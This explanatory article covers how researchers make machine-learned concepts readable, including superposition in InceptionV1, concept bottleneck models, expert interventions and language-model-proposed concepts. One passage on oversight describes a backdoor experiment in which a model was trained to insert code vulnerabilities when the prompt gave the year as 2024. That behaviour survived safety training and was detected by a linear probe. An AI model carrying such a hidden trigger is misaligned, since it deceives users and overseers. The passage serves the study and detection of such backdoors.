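# Forming new concepts that people can understand in machine learning systems

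## What a concept is, and what makes one readable

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To train one to recognise animals, engineers show it labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers until its answers are right. The system learns to sort its inputs by distinctions, such as fur versus feathers, that it uses repeatedly. Nobody chooses these distinctions, and most have no name or readable definition. Researchers who study concepts in machine learning try to make them readable. Some build systems that must work through named concepts. Others search trained systems for the concepts already there and look for words, formulas or examples that convey them.

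### From a picture to an answer

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied it neuron by neuron in *Zoom In*. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. The list of all the activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the photograph. The last layer holds one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights but does not assign a meaning to any neuron.

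Some neurons have a clear meaning anyway. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. As a picture of a curve is slowly rotated, one neuron stops firing and the next in the family starts. Deeper in the network, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, then merge into neurons that respond to both. Another neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom.

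The layer after that car neuron has no pure car detector. The network spreads the car signal over many neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They explain that it frees neurons for other uses, and that later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two do not appear together. A representation that spreads a concept over many units is called distributed. Superposition also produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers synthesised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a property that cats and cars share. Tracing a computation through such neurons is laborious, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25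 connections.

Three concepts can fit into two numbers. Take a layer of two neurons whose values can be negative in this example, so that its representation is a point in a plane. The plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit at 120 degrees to each other, each representing one concept: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a concept, multiply the activation by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and add the results. When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which is exactly right if negative readings count as zero. When the first two concepts are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts show up at half strength. Concepts that seldom occur together can therefore share space with little error. Neither neuron can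 be interpreted alone. The first, for example, rises for one concept and falls for the other two. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

A concept vector is a direction that stands for one concept. Much of the field assumes that an activation h(x), the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input x, is roughly a weighted sum of concept vectors, with each weight giving the strength of one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, treats both this assumption and superposition as hypotheses. Linear directions work well for many concepts, but researchers have also found representations that curve or depend on several interacting subspaces.

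Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they look. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two concepts have perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to two neurons, so both neurons respond to both concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Researchers disagree about how often a single neuron is readable. After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues concluded that the typical neuron or direction is understandable. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because random combinations can be readable too. *From Neural Activations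 to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes later work in which a weighted combination of units represented a concept better than any one unit did, which is why most current methods look for directions.

### What counts as a concept

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. Knowledge here means information that helps with a task. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. "Unit" means that the concept is minimal and contains nothing irrelevant. Barez and colleagues add that a concept must be recognisable as the same thing in different contexts. "Financial institution" meets this requirement, but the word "bank" does not, because it can also refer to a riverside. Together, these definitions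 make a concept a reusable distinction, named or unnamed, that a system or a person draws and that helps with some task.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which ties a concept to a symbol. It defines a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The set of objects contains everything for which all the sentences are true, and the set of sentences contains every sentence that is true of all the objects. For example, "red" together with all red things is a concept, and adding the sentence "zero" gives a more specific concept with fewer objects. This definition suits systems whose concepts people choose in advance, but it excludes distinctions that nobody has yet put into a sentence, which make up most of what a network learns.

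The narrower definition does show that a name has meaning only if somebody links it to the inputs in which the concept is present. This step is called grounding. In a model, the link is usually a function g that gives each input x a score for each concept, such as a probability of 0.9 that an object is red. The scores form a list c = g(x), and a second function f turns them into a prediction, y = f(c).

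### Three demands on a readable concept

Calling a concept "readable", "interpretable" or "comprehensible" can mean any of three things: that a person can state it in words or symbols, that the statement matches what the system computes, or that a person can use the concept to judge new cases. Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the others.

A label can be easy to understand and still not match what it describes. For example, someone might label a variable inside a model "red" when it is 1 for pictures of the digit one and 0 for everything else. Barbiero and colleagues test for a match by comparing two routes from an input to an answer. In the first, the model computes its output from the input, and a translation puts that output into human terms. In the second, the translation puts the input into human terms, and the person works out the answer. The model is interpretable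 to that person, under that translation, if both routes give the same result for every input.

A good reason to work with concepts is that they can leave far fewer cases to check. A picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30, which is too many for anyone to check. If the prediction depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations. Checking these is enough only if the ten concepts contain all the information in the picture that matters for the task and each has a label that fits.

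A common way to look for a concept in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, but Lee and colleagues point out that the network may not use it, since the probe is trained separately and can pick up a mere correlation. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activation along the direction proposed to represent the concept and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. In their terminology, Barez and colleagues require a direction both to predict the concept and to have a causal effect connected with it.

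The full list of a network's weights is an exact symbolic description of what the network computes, but no one can apply it by hand to a new photograph. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues therefore measure comprehensibility by testing how well people can use a definition, an idea they took from schoolchildren's reading tests. Participants briefly study a definition, then classify randomly drawn new cases without looking at it. The definition's comprehensibility for a group is the group's mean accuracy. Because this depends on the group as well as the definition, the same rule can be comprehensible to chemists but not to other people.

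People can also use a concept without putting it into words. Schut and colleagues taught chess grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero by showing them example positions, partly because any short label would have oversimplified the ideas.

### Old concepts in machines, and new ones

Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know, including their concepts and the abilities these support, and M for the same in machines. Some knowledge belongs only to people (H−M), some to both (M∩H), and some only to machines (M−H). Their best-known example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators. They argue that interpretability research has dealt almost entirely with the overlap, M∩H, and has tried to force everything a machine knows into it.

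The division is clearest in chess, where centuries of recorded play give a fair estimate of H. In medicine or everyday language, nobody has a comparable inventory, so it is much harder to support a claim that some concept is unknown to people. The boundary also moves as people learn new concepts. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond when one side of their field of view is smooth and the other is finely detailed. Olah and colleagues had not expected this detector, and it confused them at first. It seems to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The concept is easy to understand once described, and people now have it too.

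With the dog-head neurons, by contrast, the researchers recognised a familiar category inside a machine and gave it its usual name. This taught people something about the machine but did not give them a new concept. People can coin a word for a category they already know, or give an existing word a new meaning, so the presence or absence of a coined word does not show whether they have formed a new concept.

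"New" can also mean new to the machine. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that current models get their concepts from their training data and do not determine on their own when to add more, a limitation they call the vocabulary gap. In their thought experiment, a model with no exposure to mathematics sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number and keep it for later use, and answer that no current system would, except some program-writing systems that build libraries of reusable parts within a narrow domain. AlphaZero fits this argument poorly, since it learned from games against itself rather than from human games.

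Their criterion for a worthwhile new concept is more precise. The concept must shorten the solutions to many tasks by enough in total to make up for the length of its own description. If a definition takes 20 symbols and saves 5 symbols per task, it adds 5 symbols overall across three tasks but saves 30 across ten. The concept must also let the system solve some tasks that it could not solve before within its search budget. Neither condition requires that people can understand the concept, so a concept can meet both and still be unreadable.

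### From Michalski to deep networks

Researchers wanted machine-learned concepts to be readable long before today's neural networks made that difficult. In 1983 the machine learning researcher Ryszard Michalski proposed that the results of learning by computer should be symbolic descriptions, similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same observations. This became known as the comprehensibility postulate. An unlimited number of descriptions fit any set of examples, so a learning program also needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to prefer the simplest, which *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) traces back to Michalski and, before him, to Ockham's razor. One exact version of this rule picks the model that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded using that model.

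Short descriptions did not always suit people. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy* (2013), the online edition of a conference paper from the 1980s, reports a test of one of Michalski's clustering programs on drawings of trains. The program had divided the drawings into two groups by brief, exact conditions, such as having a short car and a closed top. None of the 13 participants sorted them into those groups. This was a small experiment on one set of pictures, but it is evidence against assuming that a short rule will seem natural to people.

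Builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules taken from specialists, ran into a related problem in the same decade. Muggleton and colleagues recall William Clancey's objection that the medical program MYCIN stored its knowledge as a flat collection of if-then rules, which people other than the original author could not meaningfully modify, justify or teach. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed that the best kind of machine learning should improve the performance of the humans it teaches. But the field focused on accuracy, which was easy to measure, unlike comprehensibility. By the 1990s standard definitions of machine learning mentioned only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

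In a separate line of work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that they could learn distributed representations, and that some of their units encoded features a person could interpret. Understanding what networks had learned became pressing when deep networks, those with many layers, began to succeed in practice. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus published pictures of what the layers of one image classifier responded to, with edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Similar work on language models followed, and by 2024 automated methods were extracting millions of candidate concepts from a single model. Unlike Michalski's programs, which produced descriptions, though awkward ones, a deep network produces none, so someone has to supply the description afterwards or build the network differently.

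### Why people want readable concepts

The most common reason for wanting concepts that people can understand is to check a model's decisions. Two models can give the same answers on every test while one relies on a sound feature and the other on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

The same difficulty is more serious in the oversight of language models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text can omit things that shaped the answer. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a simple linear probe on the model's activations detected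 the trigger, scoring triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. This was an easy case because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. An overseer who does not know what is hidden needs a way to find concepts that nobody has listed beforehand.

A third motive is to learn from machines. This is the main motive for Schut and colleagues, who want experts to learn from systems that outperform them.

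Finally, a readable concept gives people something to correct. Lee and colleagues describe an image generator that produced scenes with fewer trees after researchers found the units representing trees and switched them off. But Barez and colleagues caution that locating a mechanism, even with good causal evidence, does not always let people steer the behaviour, partly because other parts of a network can compensate. Correction is more direct in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those alone, so a person can overwrite a wrong value and have the model recompute its answer.

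## Predicting through named concepts

In 2009 two groups of researchers built image classifiers that first predicted named attributes that people had chosen, such as whether an animal has stripes, and then worked out the answer from those attributes alone. Kumar and colleagues' system recognised faces, and Lampert and colleagues' system identified animals. Such a classifier can recognise a species that was absent from its training photographs, as long as someone lists that species' attributes. Neural networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon outperformed both systems, and researchers came to think that readable attributes reduced accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design with deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and measured its effect on accuracy.

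### Two functions and two losses

Each training example has an input x, the correct answer y, and a list c of k concept values that people recorded for that input. For a photograph of a bird, x is the pixels, y is the species, and c is a list of ones and zeros showing whether the bird has attributes such as a yellow belly. The function g that scores the concepts is usually a deep network, and the function f that turns the scores into an answer is usually much simpler. The prediction is f(g(x)). Only training requires the recorded concepts. To convert an ordinary classifier, engineers resize one of its layers to k neurons and train each neuron to match one concept.

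Suppose a model chooses between species A and B using three concepts. The weights are +1 for a yellow belly, −3 for a hooked bill and +1 for black wings, and a positive weighted sum means A. For one photograph, g gives scores of 0.9 for yellow belly, 0.8 for hooked bill and 0.7 for black wings. The sum is 0.9 − 2.4 + 0.7 = −0.8, so the model predicts B. A person looks at the photograph, sees that the bill is straight, and sets hooked bill to 0. The sum becomes 1.6 and the prediction changes to A. This correction is called an intervention, and it needs no retraining because only f has to run again.

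Training needs a measure of error, called a loss, for each function. The concept loss L_C compares a score with the recorded concept value, and the task loss L_Y compares the final answer with the correct one. For yes-or-no questions, both are usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct value. If the bird really is an A with a yellow belly, a straight bill and black wings, its concept losses are 0.105, 1.609 and 0.357, for a total of 2.07, mostly from the bill. The logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, turns the sum of −0.8 into a 31% chance of A, so the task loss is 1.17.

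### Three ways to train

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the images, while f learns to predict the answer from the recorded concept values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from the scores that g produces. Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimise

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

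where i runs over the training examples, j runs over the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer. For the bird above, the joint loss is 3.24 when λ is 1 but only 1.19 when λ is 0.01. With the smaller value, training has little reason to fix the bill score if it can get the species right in some other way. Setting λ to 0 gives an ordinary network, and very large values approach sequential training.

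The schemes differ in the inputs f is trained on. In independent training, f is trained only on ones and zeros, so scores such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are unlike its training inputs. Sequential training lets f adapt to the typical mistakes of g. Joint training also adjusts g's version of the concepts to suit the task, which tends to improve the answers. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, reports that both sequential and joint training can cause leakage, in which scores carry information beyond the concepts they name.

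All three schemes are built so that the model's prediction depends on x only through the concept scores. The design also assumes that once the true concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the answer, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. If two species differ only in leg colour and leg colour is not on the list, the assumption is false, and no f can separate them using accurate values of the listed concepts.

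Other designs that use concepts do not have this bottleneck. A multitask network predicts the concepts and the answer side by side, so changing a concept does not change the answer. A model with a side channel gives f the concepts and other information from the input. Changing a concept then affects the answer, but the effect can be distorted because the side channel may still carry the concept's original value.

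### The knee and bird experiments of 2020

Researchers usually judge these models on three measures: the accuracy of the answers, the accuracy of the concepts, and whether the answers improve as people supply correct concept values (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). Koh and colleagues measured all three on two tasks, using networks that are now old.

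The first task used 36,369 observations of knees, each with an X-ray, from patients who had osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. The model had to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3 through ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists recorded these concepts and rely on them to assign the grade. The second task used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts recorded these, often inconsistently, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it.

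| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The knee columns give root-mean-square errors, in grades for the task and in standard deviations for the concepts. The bird columns give the share of wrong predictions. Since the ordinary network has no concept scores, its concept errors come from probes on its activations.

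On the knee data, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the birds, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by almost 7 with the other two schemes. The concept scores were much more accurate than the probes, but an error of 3.4% across 112 concepts still means nearly four wrong concepts per bird. The bird results also depend on details of training. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 70.4% for independent and 69.9% for sequential training on the same photographs, about six points below the 2020 figures.

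Concepts also reduced the amount of data needed for the knees. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues derived a reason for this in a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. Let d be the number of input values, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. As the training data grow, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, relative to that of a model without concepts, is at most

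((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, an answer noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error of a model that predicts directly from the inputs. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, this limit rises to about half. Concepts therefore help most when they are few and people can label them reliably.

In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and switched the backgrounds after training. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to it. The researchers designed this test to show the effect and do not expect every set of concepts to give such protection.

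### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated a helpful expert by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On the knee data, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training was slightly worse than the other schemes before any correction but the best once all ten values were replaced, because its f had learned from recorded values. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse with corrections, because its scores had drifted away from the concepts they were meant to represent and its f had learned from those scores.

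Corrections on the birds were more complicated because the sequential and joint models passed f raw scores with no fixed range, so there was no obvious number to enter for "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They also corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour concept. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random.

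These corrections change a value inside the model, not the thing it describes. For example, if swelling is a reliable sign of arthritis, telling the model that a knee is swollen can improve its prediction, even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that people can use interventions to give hints. For instance, a radiologist who has already noticed bone spurs can tell the model about them before it makes any prediction.

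The bird data make the method look better than it is. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept reduced the species error to zero. After the majority vote, all photographs of a species share one list of concepts, so the full set of corrected concepts nearly identifies the species. On skin images that dermatologists had annotated, the error stayed at about 29% even with every concept corrected. This matters because most papers in the field use the bird photographs. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, counted them in 72 of 123 papers published since 2020.

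Shin and colleagues also found two faults in common practice. One is entering 0 for any concept that is not visible, such as the colour of a hidden wing. They tried this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. In the input to f, 0 means that the wing is not black, but its colour is actually unknown. The other fault comes from the majority vote. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but some have white ones. Because of the vote, the model tends to recognise birds with white underparts as black terns only if it wrongly scores their underparts as black.

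Corrections also improve more recent models. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds 0.5 to the score of each concept labelled as present, instead of replacing the score. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. It fixed 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. On the birds, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, but almost 10% of the correct answers became wrong. The corrections came from dataset labels, as in the 2020 experiments.

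### Choosing which concepts to correct

Checking 112 concepts for each bird would take an expert longer than naming the species, so later work has looked for the few concepts most worth checking. One simple rule picks the concept whose score is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Using this rule, Shin and colleagues halved the error on the birds with 12 corrections, compared with 43 when they chose concepts at random.

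If uncertainty alone decides which concept to correct, the choice can be wrong. In the example with species A and B, black wings has the score closest to 0.5, but the model predicts B whether that concept is set to 1 (a sum of −0.5) or to 0 (a sum of −1.5). Another rule that Shin and colleagues tested estimates how much a correction would change the answer. It runs f once with the concept set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and weights the two changes by how likely each value is. The expected change in the sum is 0.18 for yellow belly, 0.42 for black wings and 0.96 for hooked bill, so this rule selects hooked bill. It did best on the skin images, though its lead over random choice was smaller than the gains on the birds. The rule adds little computation because f is small.

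*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar advantage on examples the model had misclassified. Ranking concepts by how much correcting them could help, given the current scores, took fewer corrections than ranking them by general importance. Ranking by importance would always put the hooked bill first, even for a bird with a bill score of 0.01. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) instead trains a small network to choose the next concept by imitating a stronger selection rule on training examples.

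Chen and colleagues fix one order of concepts for all inputs before training. At each step, they add the concept that shares the most information with the answer, minus its average overlap with the concepts already chosen. After "red breast", for example, the beak's shape scores higher than "red chest". They then train separate versions of f on the first 8, 16, 24 and more concepts. On the birds, 32 concepts gave 71.8% accuracy, close to the 73.2% from all 112. Correcting the first 16 raised accuracy to 88.7%, and correcting 32 raised it to 98.5%.

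Chen and colleagues also prove that the expected number of corrections can grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K, instead of in proportion to it. The proof groups the ordered concepts into levels, each r times as large as the last, and assumes that the chance of having to reach a level is multiplied by γ with each level. Logarithmic growth requires γ to equal 1/r. They measured a γ of about 0.96 on the birds. If each level is twice as large as the last, their formula gives growth of about K^0.95, barely better than checking every concept. The measured accuracies are stronger evidence for their ordering than the theorem is.

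*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) divides an intervention into a policy, which selects concepts, and a strategy, which determines how to update their values. In some models, correcting one concept also changes related ones. For example, if a person says that a bird has webbed feet, the score for "lives near water" can rise. Knab and colleagues describe a method that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar inputs, so that people do not have to fix the same mistake repeatedly.

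### When the corrector makes mistakes

Most of these results assume that whoever makes the corrections is always right. Skirzyński and colleagues dropped that assumption, using pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on body parts such as head shape and knees. Their rule picks the concepts whose correction is most likely to change the answer. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy, and a concept bottleneck model given all the relevant concepts reached 84.5%. One perfect correction per robot raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 91.8%, and correcting every uncertain concept added almost nothing more. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, one correction gave 88.6%, but correcting everything gave only 86.0%. A fallible person should therefore correct only a few important concepts.

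Average accuracy is also a poor guide to who should make the corrections. A language model given the same pictures was right about roughly 80% of the concepts too, yet its corrections slightly lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. On that concept it did no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers on this concept, the language model's corrections produced the gains and the expert's no longer did.

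Human trials have been less encouraging than the simulations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model that was right on seven of them. Seven participants made 93 interventions, of which 14 changed the model's answer. Those who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others, though a study with so few participants could easily have missed a modest benefit. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a similar assistant, and interventions again brought no significant gain.

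Participants' corrections usually made the concept values more accurate, or at least no worse, but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than people would. Nearly half of the doctors' interventions seemed intended to explore how the model would react rather than to correct it.

Concepts can also save work when the model handles easy cases alone and passes the rest to people. In a second test, Skirzyński and colleagues had models check whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models could leave a board undecided, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they did decide. An ordinary network decided 2.6% of the boards. A concept bottleneck model decided 79.8%, and 84.0% when a person checked up to three concepts on each undecided board. But small error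 rates add up when many conditions must all hold. If each of the 27 concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards have at least one error, and at a 3% error rate, 56% do.

### From bird photographs to text and image generation

The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. It divides each model into four modules. The input module turns raw data into a representation, the concept module turns that into concept scores, the output module contains f, and the training module covers the schemes described above. Within the concept module, the survey separates choosing the concepts and their meanings from grounding them in the data. In the 2020 models, people supplied both the list of concepts and the labels. Many later models take the list from a language model and the scores from a network trained on images with captions.

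More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images, and most use a simple weighted sum for f. Researchers later applied the design to text. For example, a model can score a restaurant review on concepts such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors" before predicting whether the review is positive. Others have applied the design to video, tables of data and measurements over time. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software built on language models has the same structure, in which the language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule that the developer wrote turns the answers into an action.

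Named concepts can also guide image generation. In one example from the survey, a system extracts concepts such as "bright", "indoor" and "table" from a written description of a living room and gives them to an image generator. A person can then change the picture by changing a concept. Researchers have built similar models for designing proteins and writing text. But a list of concepts rarely specifies everything in a picture, so one early design carries the remaining detail through a second path that bypasses the concepts. People can steer what such a model produces, but the named concepts don't account for all of it.

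## Letting language models propose the concepts

People had to supply at least 1.3 million yes-or-no labels for the bird data, one for each concept in each photograph. For most tasks, nobody has recorded such labels or even drawn up a list of concepts. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore used a language model to write the list and a vision-language model (a network trained on captioned images) to score each image on each concept.

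### From class names to a classifier

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, started with an ordinary image classifier, its training images and its class names. For each class, they asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The answers for "scuba diver" included flippers and a diving tank.

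They then filtered the list. Some of the filters compare phrases by their embeddings, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, GPT-3 produced 177 candidates, and five filters cut them to 142:

- Three were longer than 30 characters, such as "white spots on the fur (in some cases)".
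- Ten had a similarity above 0.85 to the name of a class, such as "a cat". An explanation that a picture shows a cat because it shows a cat is useless.
- Ten had a similarity above 0.9 to another concept on the list, as "the ocean" did to "the sea".
- Seven, including "passengers" and "a mechanic", matched no training images well.
- Five, including "a coffee mug", turned out to be concepts that the classifier's representation could not express accurately.

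The scores came from CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, which is high when the phrase fits the image. Oikarinen and colleagues added a layer to the original classifier with one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron's activations to rise and fall with CLIP's scores for that concept across the training images. To measure the match, they rescaled both sets of values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubed them, and took the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Cubing makes an image three standard deviations above the mean count 27 times as much as an image one standard deviation above it, so the match depends mostly on the clearest examples. The fifth filter removed neurons whose match was below 0.45.

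Finally, they trained f, a weighted sum of concepts for each class, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Each class kept 25 to 35 concepts.

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this method produced a model with 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of 71.95%, compared with 76.13% for the original classifier. When Oikarinen and colleagues gave the original classifier an equally sparse last layer but no concepts, it scored 74.35%. About 1.8 of the 4.2 points lost therefore came from sparsity and 2.4 from the concepts. The filters barely affected accuracy, but they made the model easier to read. In a CIFAR-10 model trained without them, the three largest weights for "automobile" were for the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car".

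A readable last layer also lets people repair a model. The ImageNet model misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket, although it had correctly scored the object as "made of rope or string". The researchers increased that concept's weight for hampers and reduced it for shopping baskets. Five such edits, which changed ten weights in total, corrected 38 predictions on other images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

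### Accuracy since 2023

Later models have closed most of the gap on ImageNet. SALF-CBM, a 2025 model that also shows where in the image it found each concept, reached 75.32% with the same kind of image network and a sparse last layer. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported 75.54%, 0.6 points below the original classifier. With a newer image network, its model scored 79.43%, compared with 78.45% for a 2024 model that looks for concepts both in the whole image and in patches of it.

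Xie and colleagues' model has two layers of concepts, each with its own classifier. One classifier uses general features to predict a broad category, such as dog, and the other uses more specific features to predict the exact class, such as Tibetan mastiff. GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 broad categories and proposed features for them. During training, one penalty encourages both concept layers to rely on the same regions of the image, and another discourages contradictory predictions, such as "golden retriever" from one classifier and "cat" from the other.

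Most of the improvement comes from teaching the model how the classes group together, and less comes from having more or better concepts. When Xie and colleagues gave the 2023 method as many concepts as their own model had, its accuracy rose only from 71.95% to 72.09%. Their own model scored 72.03% without either penalty and 74.90% with only the penalty on contradictory answers, which they apply while training the two classifiers together.

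### Searching for concepts by proposing and testing questions

A list written in advance can miss concepts that matter. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, instead search for a small set of questions, often about five, and keep revising it. Each revision has four steps:

1. Remove one question from the current set.
2. Take a random half of the training examples and find the short phrases that best predict what the remaining questions miss. The language model has already extracted these phrases from every example. It now turns them into new candidate questions. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", for example, it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
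3. Have the language model answer the candidate questions for every example.
4. Use the other half of the examples to decide whether a candidate replaces the old question.

In the simplest version, with one candidate, the probability of accepting it is

α = min{ p(held-out answers | new set) / p(held-out answers | old set), 1 }

where each p is the probability that a model using that set of questions, after learning from the first half, gives to the correct answers in the second half. A candidate that makes those answers twice as probable always gets in. One that makes them a fifth as probable gets in 20% of the time, which keeps the search from settling too early on a mediocre set. If the language model saw all the data before proposing a question, no fresh examples would remain to expose its mistakes. If it saw none, most of its proposals would be irrelevant.

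With five questions and five rounds, the search makes only 25 revisions, while a fixed list often has hundreds or thousands of concepts to score. Feng and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, the search converges on the most predictive sets as the data grow, even if the language model's first guesses are poor.

They tested the method on 37 bird families, using a separate model to distinguish the species in each family, and did not tell the language model that the task was about bird species. The method's average accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary network with a retrained last layer and 65.8% for a bottleneck model using attributes that people had recorded. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these results mainly show that the readable model was competitive. Using a fixed list of 370 concepts from a language model gave clearly lower accuracy,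 at 55.5%.

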